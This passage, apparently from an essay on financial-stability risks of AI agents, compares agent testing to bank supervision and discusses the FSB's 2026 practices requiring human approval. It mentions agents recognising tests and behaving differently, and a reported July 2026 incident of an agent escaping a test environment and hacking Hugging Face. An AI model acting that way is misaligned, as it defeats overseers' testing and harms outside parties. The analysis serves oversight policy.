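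AI agents are easier to test than banks. If a fault appears in one situation out of 1,000, a developer who tries 3,000 randomly chosen situations has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Bank supervisors have had only a few banking crises to help them estimate the right level of capital. A developer can also give an update to 5% of the agents first and watch the results, so that a bad update can't affect all of them at once.

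But the 3,000 situations have to resemble the ones the agents will meet. Running one situation 3,000 times would reveal little about the others, and attackers look for situations that the developer has not tried. Nagaraj and Lee add that an agent may recognise a test and behave differently. Banks similarly shrink their balance sheets for year-end measurements, but supervisors can at least check them in other months. If testers can't tell whether an agent has recognised the test, they don't know how far to trust a good result.

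A firm usually can't test its agents alongside its rivals' agents, although the rivals' reactions may cause the worst losses. The pension funds that planned to borrow from the same dealers would each have passed an individual test. A supervisor or an exchange could run a joint trial, but firms would have to share software they normally keep secret. They would also need to repeat the trial often, because a new model version, tool or set of instructions can change how an agent behaves.

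Easy copying also contributes to the problem, because a faulty update can reach every user as quickly as a correction. At Knight Capital, the attempt to fix one computer made the other seven fail. Switching the agents off may also be hard once a bank relies on them to make its payments. Good testing should make failures rarer and allow looser limits on actions that people can reverse, but it is a much weaker reason to let an agent do something irreversible.

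### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors have so far concentrated on how each firm controls its own agents. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board published draft practices for using AI. These asked firms to limit what agents may do and to require human approval for risky actions, such as payments above a certain size, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. CNA also cites a survey in which 52% of financial firms and other respondents from the sector said they were using agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots.

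The final version appeared on October 15, 2026. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that it contains twelve practices, four on governing a firm's use of AI and eight on managing the risks from a system's first plans to its retirement. The Board also warned that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions, which is a reason to retest it after each change.

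The final version is stricter about agents than the draft. It calls for more intensive human oversight of risky uses and clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. CNA adds that policymakers had grown more worried about AI systems getting around safeguards after incidents such as one in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now notes that agents don't reason like people. Another reason to avoid the comparison is that agents' mistakes can be correlated. A thousand employees rarely all make the same mistake in the same minute, so a manager can learn a lot by checking a few of them each day.

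Requiring approval before a payment could prevent irreversible harm, but a threshold for single payments doesn't limit the total. If agents need approval only for payments above $10,000, a thousand agents could each pay $9,000 to the wrong person, and the firm would lose $9 million without anyone having approved a payment. The firm would also need a trigger based on the total its agents had paid in the past hour or day. Neither trigger can be too sensitive, because a person who has to approve hundreds of payments an hour may stop reading them.

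The practices are not binding, and those that CNA and PYMNTS describe concern each firm's own agents, so they are closer to microprudential rules than to macroprudential ones. The Board's work on shared suppliers comes closer to addressing the system as a whole. In October 2025 it encouraged national authorities to use a set of indicators to monitor dependence on AI suppliers, but said that this monitoring was at an early stage and that authorities lacked data and common definitions, as PYMNTS reported. Without knowing which firms use which models, supervisors can't calculate even the simple monoculture index.

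Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review (2026) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which says that a regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decision. They conclude that regulators can't rely on checking firms after the event and should extend the rules to suppliers of AI systems.

Some of the agents that could cause a crisis will belong to bank customers rather than financial firms. Barr warned in November that such agents could speed up a bank run. A bank can limit what its own agents do, but its customers choose theirs, and many may choose the same one. Limits on withdrawals might slow such a run but could also make it start sooner, as with private credit funds.
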